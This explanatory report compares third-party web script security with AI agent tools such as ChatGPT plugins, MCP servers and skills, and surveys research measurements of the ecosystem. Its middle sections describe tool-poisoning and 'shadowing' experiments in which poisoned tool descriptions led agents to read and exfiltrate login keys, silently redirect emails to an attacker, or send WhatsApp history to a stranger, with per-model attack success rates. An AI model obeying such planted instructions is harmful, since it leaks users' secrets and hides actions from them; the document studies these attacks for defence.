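The researchers also surveyed 227 web developers. About two thirds could identify the main threats from outside files, but most did not know important details of SRI, such as that the browser still loads a file when its hash is malformed. Most added hashes by hand. Copying therefore spreads good and bad practice equally well, as the bloggers who copied a misspelt Google address had already shown.

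### Quality that buyers cannot see

A site owner who wanted a safe supplier would have trouble recognising one. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show how badly a market can work when buyers have this problem.

Suppose that the quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows x. At a price p of up to 2, the owners who sell are those whose cars are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on sale is p/2. To a buyer, an average car is worth

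1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. A price above 2 doesn't help, because the average quality is then 1, and such a car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Nobody buys at any price, although every sale would have benefited both sides.

Scripts don't quite fit Akerlof's model, because most are free and their price can't fall. But suppliers can put less effort into security, since it wins them few customers if nobody can see it. Good suppliers also stayed in the market, contrary to what the model would suggest, and Google, which runs its servers well, became the largest of them. Akerlof offers an explanation for this too. Buyers who can't judge quality turn to guarantees, licences and brand names, because they can punish a known brand by not buying from it again. He warns that such remedies can concentrate power, which is roughly what happened with scripts.

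Independent reviews can also help, but it matters who pays for them. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated the security of products it intended to use. Later European and international schemes let the vendor choose and pay the evaluator, and according to Anderson, vendors looked for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the international scheme and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, but the incentive to be lenient is clear, and a marketplace that earns money from the tools it reviews would have a similar one.

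### What did change behaviour

Settings have spread fastest when platforms turned them on by default. The Report-To header specifies where browsers send reports, for example about failed connections. About 12,000 of the top million sites used it in 2020, and 289,021 did in June 2026, according to Helme. Cloudflare switches on this kind of error reporting for its customers, and its own address appears in about 97% of the headers. Site owners usually have to set up reports of CSP violations themselves, and only 4.8% of the sites with a CSP had done so. Error reports don't protect anyone from a malicious script, so this is evidence only of how settings spread.

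It's harder to tell what fines achieved. Ticketmaster cleaned up its payment page before the regulator fined it, so the damage from the breach may have been enough to prompt the change. Other companies may have noticed the fine, but nobody seems to have measured whether they changed their pages in response.

The payment-card industry went further and made rules about scripts. Two requirements in its security standard, which the PCI Security Standards Council writes, took effect on 31 March 2025, and the council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) explains them. A business must confirm that each script on its payment page is authorised, assure the script's integrity and keep an inventory with a written reason for every script. It must also have a system that alerts staff to unauthorised changes in what customers' browsers receive, and run it at least weekly unless the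 business's own risk analysis supports another interval.

These rules require site owners to do what they had mostly neglected, but they have large gaps. They don't apply to shops that send customers to a payment company's own website, even though a malicious script could send those customers to a fake one instead. Two months before the rules took effect, the Council also dropped both rules from the questionnaire for merchants who outsource all handling of card data. *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (Malone, 2025) attributes this change to feedback about the rules' complexity.

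Those merchants must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria* says that merchants that embed a payment company's form in their page can rely on that company's assurance that its product protects the payment page. Report URI's *PCI DSS 6.4.3 & 11.6.1* objects that this assurance covers only the form, while a card thief would put the malicious script in the page around it. Report URI sells script monitoring and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because the payment company doesn't choose the shop's other scripts.

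The rules have since tightened a little. Report URI says that since August 2026, a merchant undergoing a full assessment can no longer decide with only its assessor that the script rules don't apply. The card brands or the merchant's bank must also agree.

There is little evidence yet on whether payment pages have become safer. cside's *Client Side Attack Report Q3 2026* (2026) found that at least 48% of the distinct scripts on the payment pages cside monitors were loaded by other scripts, and that about 65% of the pages had chains at least three scripts long. cside's customers are probably more careful than most shops. Without figures from before 2025, it's impossible to say whether the chains have become shorter, but they were still common more than a year after the rules began.

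### Seven predictions

If similar incentives apply to agent tools, the web's record supports seven predictions. As of late 2026, agents have been using MCP for two years, so anyone making these predictions can already see some of what happened. Each prediction therefore needs a result that would count against it.

1. Nearly all agents in regular use will load outside tools, and most of what those tools load in turn will be undeclared. About nine in ten websites run outside scripts, and many owners could not have named all their suppliers. This is wrong if a quarter or more of agents use no outside tools, or if hosts commonly show users the whole chain.

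2. Reuse will concentrate on a few suppliers. In 2016, four companies each had content on more than 10% of the top million sites. If no supplier's tools or code packages reach 10% of agents, the prediction fails.

3. Attackers will do most of their damage through tools that people already trust, after a sale, a break-in or an update. Taking over a popular tool delivers all its users at once. The test is the number of victims, not the number of malicious listings. It fails if most victims installed something that was malicious from the day it appeared.

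4. Attackers will show reviewers a clean version, as they did with ads. This costs little when a server can recognise who is asking, or when the author can change the tool later. The evidence against it would be a large sample of malicious tools that had behaved the same way for reviewers as for users.

5. Opt-in integrity checks will stay partial. SRI became an official web recommendation in 2016, and nine years later it was on about a quarter of pages. Widespread pinning or signature checking by users whose hosts neither require it nor do it for them would refute this.

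6. Coarse permissions will not separate good tools from bad ones. Honest scripts often read cookies, which is also what a thief would want to do. The prediction is wrong if malicious tools usually request permissions that honest tools of the same kind don't need.

7. Protection will reach most users only when a platform switches it on by default or somebody becomes liable for the harm. A single important protection that most users adopted voluntarily, with neither of these pressures, would be a counterexample.

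Some of these predictions test the comparison with the web better than others. If the second proves correct, it would support the comparison only weakly, because many software markets are concentrated. The fifth and seventh overlap, so evidence for one is partly evidence for the other. The third and fourth are the most demanding tests because they concern what attackers choose to do.

### The case against the comparison

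Anderson's own rule gives a reason to doubt these predictions. Unlike site owners, people who install a bad plugin often suffer the harm themselves. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who thought people might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but not even $1 to stop their computers being used to attack Amazon. Because agent tools often resemble the $100 case, users may demand safe tools and adopt protections without waiting for a default or a fine.

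But wanting a safe tool doesn't help users recognise one. In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, buyers bear the whole cost of a bad car, and the market still collapses. Self-interest should therefore help most with protections that users can understand and switch on, and least with choosing between two tools that look alike.

Agent marketplaces can also remove a malicious tool for everyone who looks for it there, ban the author and search for copies. The web mostly lacked this power, because anyone could add a script tag without permission and nobody could withdraw a script from every site, except in unusual cases such as the suspension of Polyfill.io's domain. A marketplace can also review everything before listing it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 an automated review, carried out almost entirely by a language model, had judged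 67,453 skills in ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The web's scripts never had a comparable review.

How much marketplaces use this power depends on their incentives. Anderson observed that software platforms win by attracting developers, so a new platform tends to avoid security rules that make developers' work harder, and leaves users to deal with the consequences. Even when a marketplace removes a malicious tool's listing, installed copies may remain, and so may changes the tool has made, such as false instructions written into an agent's long-term memory. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and found that the research was weak on protecting memory and on revoking abilities an agent already has. Only two of the papers were mainly about operating agents.

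The most important difference from the web may be that a model can refuse malicious instructions, while a browser runs any valid script that the page's rules allow. If a weather tool's description contains a request for the user's passwords, a model may recognise the attack and ignore it, and future models may be better at this. But refusal can't stop a plugin's scripts, because those run outside the model. Attackers can also test their wording on the same models until something works.

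### Closer precedents

Browser extensions, code packages and voice-assistant skills may be better guides to agent tools than web scripts are, because people install them from a central store or registry. They also have a history of security problems.

*An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions* (Guan, 2025) examined 36,324 extensions, most of them as they stood at the end of 2018. Of 723,798 script inclusions, only about 4% came from outside servers. Abandoned domains and similar faults were much rarer than on websites, but among scripts loaded from outside, the proportion was about the same. Extension developers were apparently no more careful than site owners. They made fewer of these mistakes because extensions keep most of their code in local files, which supports the prediction about defaults.

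Local code can go out of date. Guan checked for ten common libraries and found a version with known flaws in 21.88% of extensions. Popular extensions tended to have older libraries, so users who judged quality by the number of installs would often have been wrong.

Skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, look even more like remote agent tools, because a developer could change a skill's back end after Amazon had approved it. A study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, summarised by Koc and colleagues, also found weak vetting, arbitrary names and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Another study showed that errors in speech recognition could send users to an attacker's skill instead of the one they asked for. These findings match the third and fourth predictions, but they mainly show what attackers could have done, not how many people they harmed.

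The record also weakens the argument based on central removal. According to the studies that Koc and colleagues review, browser extensions that broke the rules stayed available after researchers had discovered them, and many resembled extensions that had already been vetted. Malicious Python packages remained available through mirrors, which are copies of the registry on other servers.

Attackers on package registries take over trusted maintainers' accounts, but they also publish new malicious packages, often under names that resemble popular ones. On the web, a new script on an unknown server had no audience until a site owner added it to a page, whereas a registry makes every new upload available to people searching for something to install. If agent marketplaces work like registries, attackers will have less need to wait until a tool is trusted, and the third prediction is the most likely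 to fail.

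## From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, ChatGPT plugins ran on their developers' servers, and OpenAI reviewed them. By 2025, many agent tools ran on users' computers and could be installed without review.

### From a reviewed store to an open protocol

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins in March 2023, and the first outside developers were 12 companies, including Expedia and Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a developer wrote a manifest, a short file describing the plugin, and ChatGPT sent its requests to the developer's server. If a user switched on a flight-search plugin, for example, its description entered the model's context, but none of its code ran on the user's computer. Before the launch, testers hired to attack the system found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

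OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store and said it would remove any that changed afterwards. But *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reports that a single person reviewed them all. Users could also install plugins from outside the store.

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up for a particular purpose without programming. It then closed the plugin system. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that users could not start new conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024 and that existing ones ended on 9 April. A custom GPT could still call outside services through "actions", which worked much like plugins and also ran on the developer's server. The GPT's creator chose these services for its users, much as a website's owner chooses which third-party scripts its visitors load. When OpenAI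 opened a store for GPTs in January 2024, it announced human and automated review.

In 2023, OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to models. Anthropic published MCP, the standard that caught on, in November 2024. It let any host connect to any server without approval from the company behind the model. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the software developer Willison (2025) says MCP servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers.

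*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, most of them written by community developers. A developer could publish one on an ordinary code-hosting site without any review, and Li and Gao found that the specialised registries had no process for vetting submissions either. Downloads of the protocol's development kits have since grown to over 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the number of users must be much smaller.

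In October 2025, Anthropic added plugins and marketplaces to Claude Code and introduced skills. Whoever runs a marketplace decides whether to review what it lists. In Claude Code, scripts in plugins and skills run on the user's computer.

### What 268 ChatGPT plugins could do

Iqbal and colleagues studied ChatGPT's plugins in the summer of 2023. They began with attacks known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, and worked out which ones a plugin, a user or the platform could carry out against the others. They then read the manifests and technical specifications of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June, and installed those that looked risky. They revised their list of attacks when a plugin led them to a new kind, or when one they had imagined proved impossible.

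The researchers carried out no attacks, and they counted a plugin as risky if it could do harm, regardless of its developer's intent. They found 35 plugins that could collect excessive personal data and 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service. Two plugins for managing servers asked users for access to those servers, and one requested the password or private key.

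Other plugins affected ChatGPT through their descriptions alone. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, instructed ChatGPT to reply in English. Once a user had switched the plugin on, ChatGPT answered in English even when the question was in Urdu and it didn't use the plugin to answer. Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed two rival travel plugins alongside it, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one they preferred.

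Each plugin had one description for people and another for the model, and the two could differ. Tira, an online beauty shop, mentioned beauty products only in the description for people, so ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries. This was probably an oversight, but a dishonest developer could have made the two descriptions differ on purpose.

Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform and referred the researchers to a separate forum for problems with the model, such as invented answers. The researchers replied that users and plugin developers were at risk too. At least one developer had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

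The researchers recommended that platforms run each plugin in its own sandbox and host the plugins' code themselves so that they could review every update, but MCP requires neither.

### Tool poisoning

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

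In the first, the researchers built a tool that added two numbers. They included instructions in its description for the model to read private files on the user's computer and include their contents in the call. When the researchers asked for a sum, the agent read the files, which contained login keys, and sent them to the tool's server. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but it showed a shortened version of the input that left out the stolen key, so the user approved what looked like simple addition.

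The second experiment added a trusted server with a tool for sending emails. The description of the adding tool now contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified a different recipient, and didn't mention the change in its replies. The attack worked without anyone using the adding tool. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing".

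Servers can also interfere with each other by accident. Li and Gao point out that if two servers offer tools with the same name, the host may call the wrong one.

An attacker can also replace a tool's harmless description with a poisoned one after installation, because hosts fetch descriptions again when they restart or when the user switches a server off and on. Willison discusses an Invariant Labs demonstration in which a tool at first offered a "fact of the day". Its description was later replaced with one that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. Some hosts showed users the original description but did not tell them when it changed.

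### Where the comparison with scripts breaks down

Third-party scripts can interfere with each other too. As soon as the page loads, a visitor counter can replace a function that the shop's own code uses, without any action by the visitor. But the counter has to run to do this, and an investigator can watch it read a form or contact an unfamiliar server.

In the email experiment, the malicious server supplied only text. The agent's log recorded a trusted tool sending an email, as the user had requested, and only the recipient was wrong. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the email tool sent the message using the permission it needed for its normal work.

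The harmful part of a poisoned description can also be plain prose. Designers of safe JavaScript subsets could ban eval because a program can reliably find it in a script. English has no comparable set of expressions to ban. "Check the customer's address before sending" might be a sensible rule from an honest developer or the first step of a theft, depending on what else the tool does with the address. Even AMZPRO's instruction to reply in English had the same form as an attack, since it told the model how to behave when the plugin was not in use.

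For the attacker, the drawback of prose is that a model may ignore it.

### How often models followed poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often poisoned tool descriptions worked. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers, used language models to draft 1,348 test cases, and checked each case by hand. Each case paired a harmless user request with one poisoned tool.

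For each test, the researchers put the poisoned tool's description into the model's context along with a real server's tools, submitted the user's request and recorded which tool the model tried to call. The attack succeeded only if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3%. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3 had the lowest rate, at 5.1%.

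The researchers tried three kinds of attack. The most successful, at 46.7%, changed one detail of a tool call, such as an email's recipient, without changing which tool the model chose. Poisoned tools that imitated a common function, such as telling the time, succeeded in 36.7% of cases, and those that posed as a background check to run before another task succeeded in 26.7%. Changing a detail may work best because the call still looks like what the user asked for.

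Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions. Their results for Qwen3 support this only in part. They tested four sizes of the model, each with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering:

| Size of Qwen3 (billions of parameters) | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
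|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every size of the model 22 to 35 percentage points more vulnerable. Size had no consistent effect, since the 14-billion-parameter version was safer than the smallest one and the 235-billion version was safer than the 32-billion one.

The models almost never recognised the attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these attacks as failures because they were meant to work through a legitimate tool, but the model had still done something the user hadn't asked for.

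The researchers took malicious text that an earlier benchmark had placed in tool results, moved it into tool descriptions, and tested it on the smallest Qwen3. It succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning and in none without. They attribute this to placement, since a result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that the model read earlier. A model's resistance to one type of attack is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

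These rates measure what a model tried to do when it was given a poisoned tool. They don't show how likely a user is to encounter one, or how often a host or an alert user would have stopped the call. On the other hand, the researchers did not tune their attacks to particular models, as a determined attacker could.

The rates are also for models from 2025 or earlier, which much more capable ones have since replaced. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* mentions a January 2026 paper in which automatically written descriptions succeeded in up to 84.2% of cases across 12 agents. That figure is a maximum, so it can't be compared with the 36.5% average, and the paper predates the models released later in 2026.

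### Twelve kinds of malicious server

An MCP server can also do harm in ways other than poisoned descriptions. Zhao and colleagues divided a server into parts, such as launch settings, start-up code and the results its tools return, and identified 12 categories of attack. They built a test server for each category and tried ten of these servers on three hosts: Cursor, the chat application Claude Desktop and a simple host based on an open-source framework. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and repeated each attack 15 times for every combination of host and model.

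Six of the attacks succeeded every time on every combination of host and model that supported them. Five of these relied on the server's code or launch settings, which the model doesn't inspect, so they show a weakness in the hosts. The sixth used false tool results, which the hosts passed to the model unfiltered, and every model relayed the malicious content to the user.

The poisoned description succeeded in 89.3% of trials, far above the MCPTox average. But Zhao and colleagues tested only one description, which they had designed, while the MCPTox average covers more than a thousand, many of them probably less convincing.

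The study's most useful result is that a host's standing instructions to the model can greatly reduce the attack's success. The poisoned description worked on GPT-4o in every trial on the simple host and in none on Cursor. When the researchers gave the simple host Cursor's instructions, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. On Cursor, the attack still worked every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, despite the same instructions. Testing a model alone therefore can't establish how safe a product built on it will be.

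The other two attacks needed separate tests. In the first, a server gave a misleading description of a resource (data it offers to the model). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the malicious resource every time. o3 selected it in only 13.3% of trials, and its responses often included doubts about the resource's authenticity. The second attack used a form that asked users for unnecessary personal information, so its success depended on the user.

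### Who is responsible for a bad tool

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) assigns most of the responsibility to the host. Hosts must obtain the user's consent before calling any tool, and should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

The consent rules are weaker than they look, because the specification follows a convention under which "must" is a formal requirement only in capital letters, and these rules use lower case. The capitals appear in a milder sentence, under which developers "SHOULD" build consent and access controls into their applications. The specification does contain binding security requirements, contrary to a claim in a June 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body. Its authorisation rules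 forbid a server to accept login tokens issued for another service, although they wouldn't stop a poisoned description.

Users are responsible for deciding which local servers to run. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server can execute any code "by virtue of being run", and that the standard connection between host and server is not a sandbox. The project expects hosts to help users decide. Under its *Security Best Practices*, a host that offers one-click installation "MUST" show the full command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval before running it. The document recommends running the server in a sandbox but does not require it.

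This division of responsibility led to a dispute in April 2026, when the security company OX Security published concerns about how hosts start local servers. The host passes a command from its settings file to the operating system, so anyone who can change that file can run a program of their choice. According to PolicyLayer's *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and declined to change the protocol. Saleme, in *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior*, agrees with Anthropic's description but sees the design as the problem. The command runs before the host has checked that it starts an MCP server.

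Anthropic's argument is good for local code, because any program that someone installs can misuse the user's privileges, and a protocol for exchanging messages can't prevent that. The argument is less convincing for tool descriptions, because users can't meaningfully consent to text that their host doesn't show them. Invariant Labs wants changes to the protocol as well as to hosts and servers, though it sells security products for agents.

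Willison doesn't think a different protocol would solve the problem. An agent that can read and send WhatsApp messages could receive the same malicious instructions in an ordinary message, without any malicious server. The specification recommends letting a human see and refuse tool calls, and he suggests that developers treat these recommendations as requirements. But he admits he has no idea how to make tool use safe in every case.

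Zhao and colleagues complain that it remains unclear which responsibilities belong to registries, hosts, model companies and users. According to the internet infrastructure company Akamai, the July 2026 version of the protocol removed or reduced some long-standing risks but gave application developers new security responsibilities.

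## What agent tools depend on, as measured in 2025 and 2026

Agent tools are harder to map than web scripts because people run them on private computers and much of what the tools need appears only in written instructions. So most researchers have studied what developers publish in marketplaces and public code repositories. A few have tried to find out how much of it people install.

### How many MCP servers there are

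Marketplace totals greatly overstate the number of valid projects. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a program called MCPCrawler and used it to collect the listings of six marketplaces in the summer of 2025. The six totals in their table add up to 48,106. After merging listings of the same project, they had 17,630 entries according to the paper's summary, or 17,313 according to its table. Removing placeholders, templates, unchanged copies and abandoned projects left 8,401 valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers and the rest were programs that connect to servers.

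On MCP.so, the largest marketplace, 43.4% of the listed servers passed the filter, compared with 26.4% on MCP Market. The researchers checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filter recognised invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy. The rule excluding projects without a change in the past 12 months doesn't seem to have been applied strictly, since 21.9% of the servers that passed had been inactive for more than a year.

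Other totals range from about 2,300 to 114,000, mainly because researchers counted different things. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, added up the entries in six registries and got 67,057 at about the same time as Guo and colleagues did their count. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 113,927 servers, but only 64,611 were unique. Toeppe and Barrak (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, kept only projects that passed several checks for evidence of MCP, removed tutorials and demonstrations, and ended with 2,297.

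The servers a study finds also depend on which directories it searches. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three directories and found 862 servers listed in all three, but 3,494 listed only in MCP.so. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, in five directories, six package registries and public code, and had found 78,302 candidate servers by June 2026. They merged entries with the same repository address, but haven't yet measured how many of these are MCP servers.

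Many listed servers don't work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 local servers at random and tried to start each one without repairing it. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages with a host. Another 37.5% never started, and 13.3% needed login details that Afsar didn't have. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), only 76 of 179 listed addresses for remote servers accepted a connection.

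An abandoned server can become dangerous if somebody else takes over its address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 2,548 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 pointed to code repositories that no longer existed. In the earlier study, Li and Gao found 212 cases in which the owner of a missing repository had deleted their GitHub account and anyone could have registered the account's name. That is about 0.4% of the 52,539 entries in the registries they checked, close to the share of popular websites that still requested scripts from expired domains in 2012.

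### Finding dependencies in written instructions

A script tag contains the exact address of a script. A skill might instead tell the agent to install pandas (a package for handling tables), draw the charts with the "chart-maker" skill and get the sales figures from the finance department's MCP server. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, built a program called SkillDepAnalyzer that turns such text into an inclusion graph. It looks for three kinds of dependency: other skills, software packages, and outside services such as MCP servers. With this invented skill, it would work roughly like this:

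1. It separates the structured fields at the top of the file, such as the skill's name and version, from the instructions below. It then collects everything in either part that might be a dependency.
2. It checks the context of each candidate. A command to install pandas counts immediately. If the text merely mentioned pandas, the program would search the package registry for that exact name and check whether the passage implied that the skill needed it. Names that appear only in examples or troubleshooting tips don't count.
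3. It searches its collection for the chart-maker skill, using details such as the repository and file path to choose between skills with the same name.
4. It analyses the chart-maker skill in the same way and adds that skill's dependencies to the graph. It also looks up the packages that pandas requires. It records the finance server but doesn't try to trace what the server depends on.
5. It repeats this for every new skill it finds, skipping those it has already visited, so that two skills that refer to each other can't trap it in a loop.

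To test the program, two researchers read 500 skills and identified 1,586 dependencies. The program found 98% of these (its recall), and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

2 × 0.92 × 0.98 / (0.92 + 0.98) ≈ 0.95

The language model DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 0.52 on the same task. Conventional scanners look only for packages, and the best of them scored 0.58 on those, compared with 0.93 for SkillDepAnalyzer. In another test, on 100 skills whose chains were three to five levels deep, SkillDepAnalyzer again scored 0.95.

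Its precision may be lower across all published skills. The researchers chose the 500 to include many dependencies, but most skills have none, and each skill without one could add a false match.

### What 1.43 million skills depend on

On 6 June 2026, the marketplace SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills from GitHub. Jia and colleagues managed to download 1,434,046 of them and ran their program on each.

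| Direct dependency | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |

Only 1.40% of the skills had a structured field that could declare a dependency. Even if all those fields were complete, at least 96% of the skills with dependencies mentioned them only in their instructions or scripts. Over 99% of skills had a name and a description, which an agent needs to choose between skills, but only 20.12% had a version number. Skill authors apparently leave out information that would help someone check a skill when the skill can run without it.

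A skill called "windows-95-web-designer" shows how far a chain of dependencies can extend. It names three other skills and no packages, so somebody who read it before installing it would have seen only those three names. The three skills refer to further skills, some of which need packages that need other packages. The complete graph contains 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages and 184 are skills and services. That is 645 further components for each one the skill names.

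Such cases are rare. The median skill had half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones, while the top 1% had at least 130 indirect dependencies for each direct one. An agent that used the web design skill wouldn't necessarily install all 1,754 packages, because the graph includes optional dependencies and an agent normally loads another skill's instructions only when a task seems to need them. The graph therefore shows what a skill could bring in, whereas a crawl of a web page records what the page loaded.

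The researchers also counted package exposures, the cases in which a skill depends on a package directly or indirectly. Exposures came through other skills 71.87% of the time for packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 73.33% of the time for packages from PyPI, the main Python registry. For example, 1,495 skills depended directly on rimraf, an npm package that deletes folders, and another 5,160 got it through other skills. A few skills with very large dependency graphs probably account for many of the exposures, so these percentages don't describe a typical skill. But 22.42% of the skills with dependencies got packages only through other skills, so their own files didn't list any.

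Many skills also depend on each other in circles. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.41% led to at least one such circle, often because different skills handled different stages of the same job. One Bitcoin collection contained 140 skills that referred to each other. A reviewer can't really approve one skill from such a group without reading the others.

### Shared names and copied files

A skill's name often isn't enough to identify it. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills shared their name with another skill, and that 99.31% of the shared names belonged to skills with different contents. If a skill's instructions say only to use "code-review", an agent may load whichever skill of that name is on the computer, even if the author meant a different one.

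Shared names can also cause errors in the study itself. When several skills match a reference, SkillDepAnalyzer ranks them by details such as repository, owner and popularity, and can pick the wrong one. The hand-labelled tests compared dependencies by a standardised name, so they might have missed some of these errors.

It's also unclear how many skills are copies. Only 0.52% of the files in the SkillsMP sample were identical to another. But *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3,797,117 skill files on GitHub in July 2026, and 50.5% of them were exact copies of another file in the collection. Neither study explains the difference, but SkillsMP may leave most copies out of its listings. If it does, the dependency study counts a skill that developers have copied into 1,000 projects about as heavily as one that nobody has copied.

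Developers copy skills because there is no central registry or package manager for them. As with a local copy of a web script, the original author can't later improve or harm the copy. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) adds that registries don't track which skills are copies of others, so an author who fixes a flaw has no list of the people who need the fix.

### How concentrated the reuse is

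Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it can also measure how unevenly developers reuse each other's work. Suppose that there are ten packages, and that other programs depend on them 100 times in total. If each package has ten dependents, the coefficient is 0. If one package has 91 dependents and the other nine have one each, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄) = 1,620 / 2,000 = 0.81

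Here xᵢ is the number of dependents of package i, n is the number of packages and x̄ is the average number of dependents. The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of packages, counting each pair twice. With ten packages, G can't exceed 0.9. A common normalisation multiplies G by n/(n − 1), so it reaches 1 when a single package has all the dependents. In this example, the normalised value is 0.90.

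Jia and colleagues report a normalised value of 0.925 for skills that other skills reuse, and 0.944 for packages. They compare these with 0.87 for npm and conclude that skills already depend on a narrow core.

The npm figure is a poor basis for comparison. It comes from *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017), whose data end in January 2017. That paper counted only the packages a program needs to install and run, while the skills study also counted optional dependencies. Whether the calculation includes unused items matters even more. If 90% of skills have no dependents and are included, the coefficient is at least 0.9, even if developers reuse the other 10% equally. Jia and colleagues don't say whether they included unused skills. Their figures show that reuse is very uneven, but not that it is more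 uneven than on npm.

A high coefficient can also occur without one dominant supplier. The 20 most reused skills received 14.12% of all links between skills, an average of 0.7% each. The 20 most reused packages received about 8.8% of the links to packages. By contrast, Google supplied content to 82% of the top million websites in 2016.

One supplier reaches well over the 10% of agents that the prediction about concentration requires, so the prediction holds. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 81.1% used one of the protocol's official development kits. A serious flaw in those kits could therefore affect most such applications. This is an easy case for the prediction, however, because developers who avoid the official kits have to write the connection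 code themselves. There is no evidence yet that any single skill or MCP server reaches 10% of agents.

Agent tools also rely on a few package registries, much as websites rely on a few CDNs. Guo and colleagues found that 55.0% of valid MCP servers were written mainly in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python, so the npm and PyPI registries probably supply code to most of them.

### Warning signs further down the chain

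Jia and colleagues searched their graphs for skills, packages and services that others had reported as malicious or vulnerable. They found 194 skills that either shared a name with a reported malicious skill or depended on one that did. For 26 of these (13.4%), the match came only through a dependency.

They also searched for suspicious text, such as commands that download a program and run it immediately. Those commands appeared in the graphs of 6,097 skills, and in 63.77% of these cases they were only in a dependency. Across six groups of patterns, the share was between 60% and 78%, so checking only the skill being installed would have missed most of the matches.

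A match is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an attack, since legitimate installers also download and run programs. The package counts are even weaker evidence. The graphs of 3,413 skills included axios, a popular package that attackers had once compromised, and 98% of these skills depended on it indirectly. But the count includes every skill that led to axios, whether or not it could have installed a malicious version. In the cases the researchers inspected, the installation instructions didn't pin axios to a version, so an agent following them would install whichever one it was offered.

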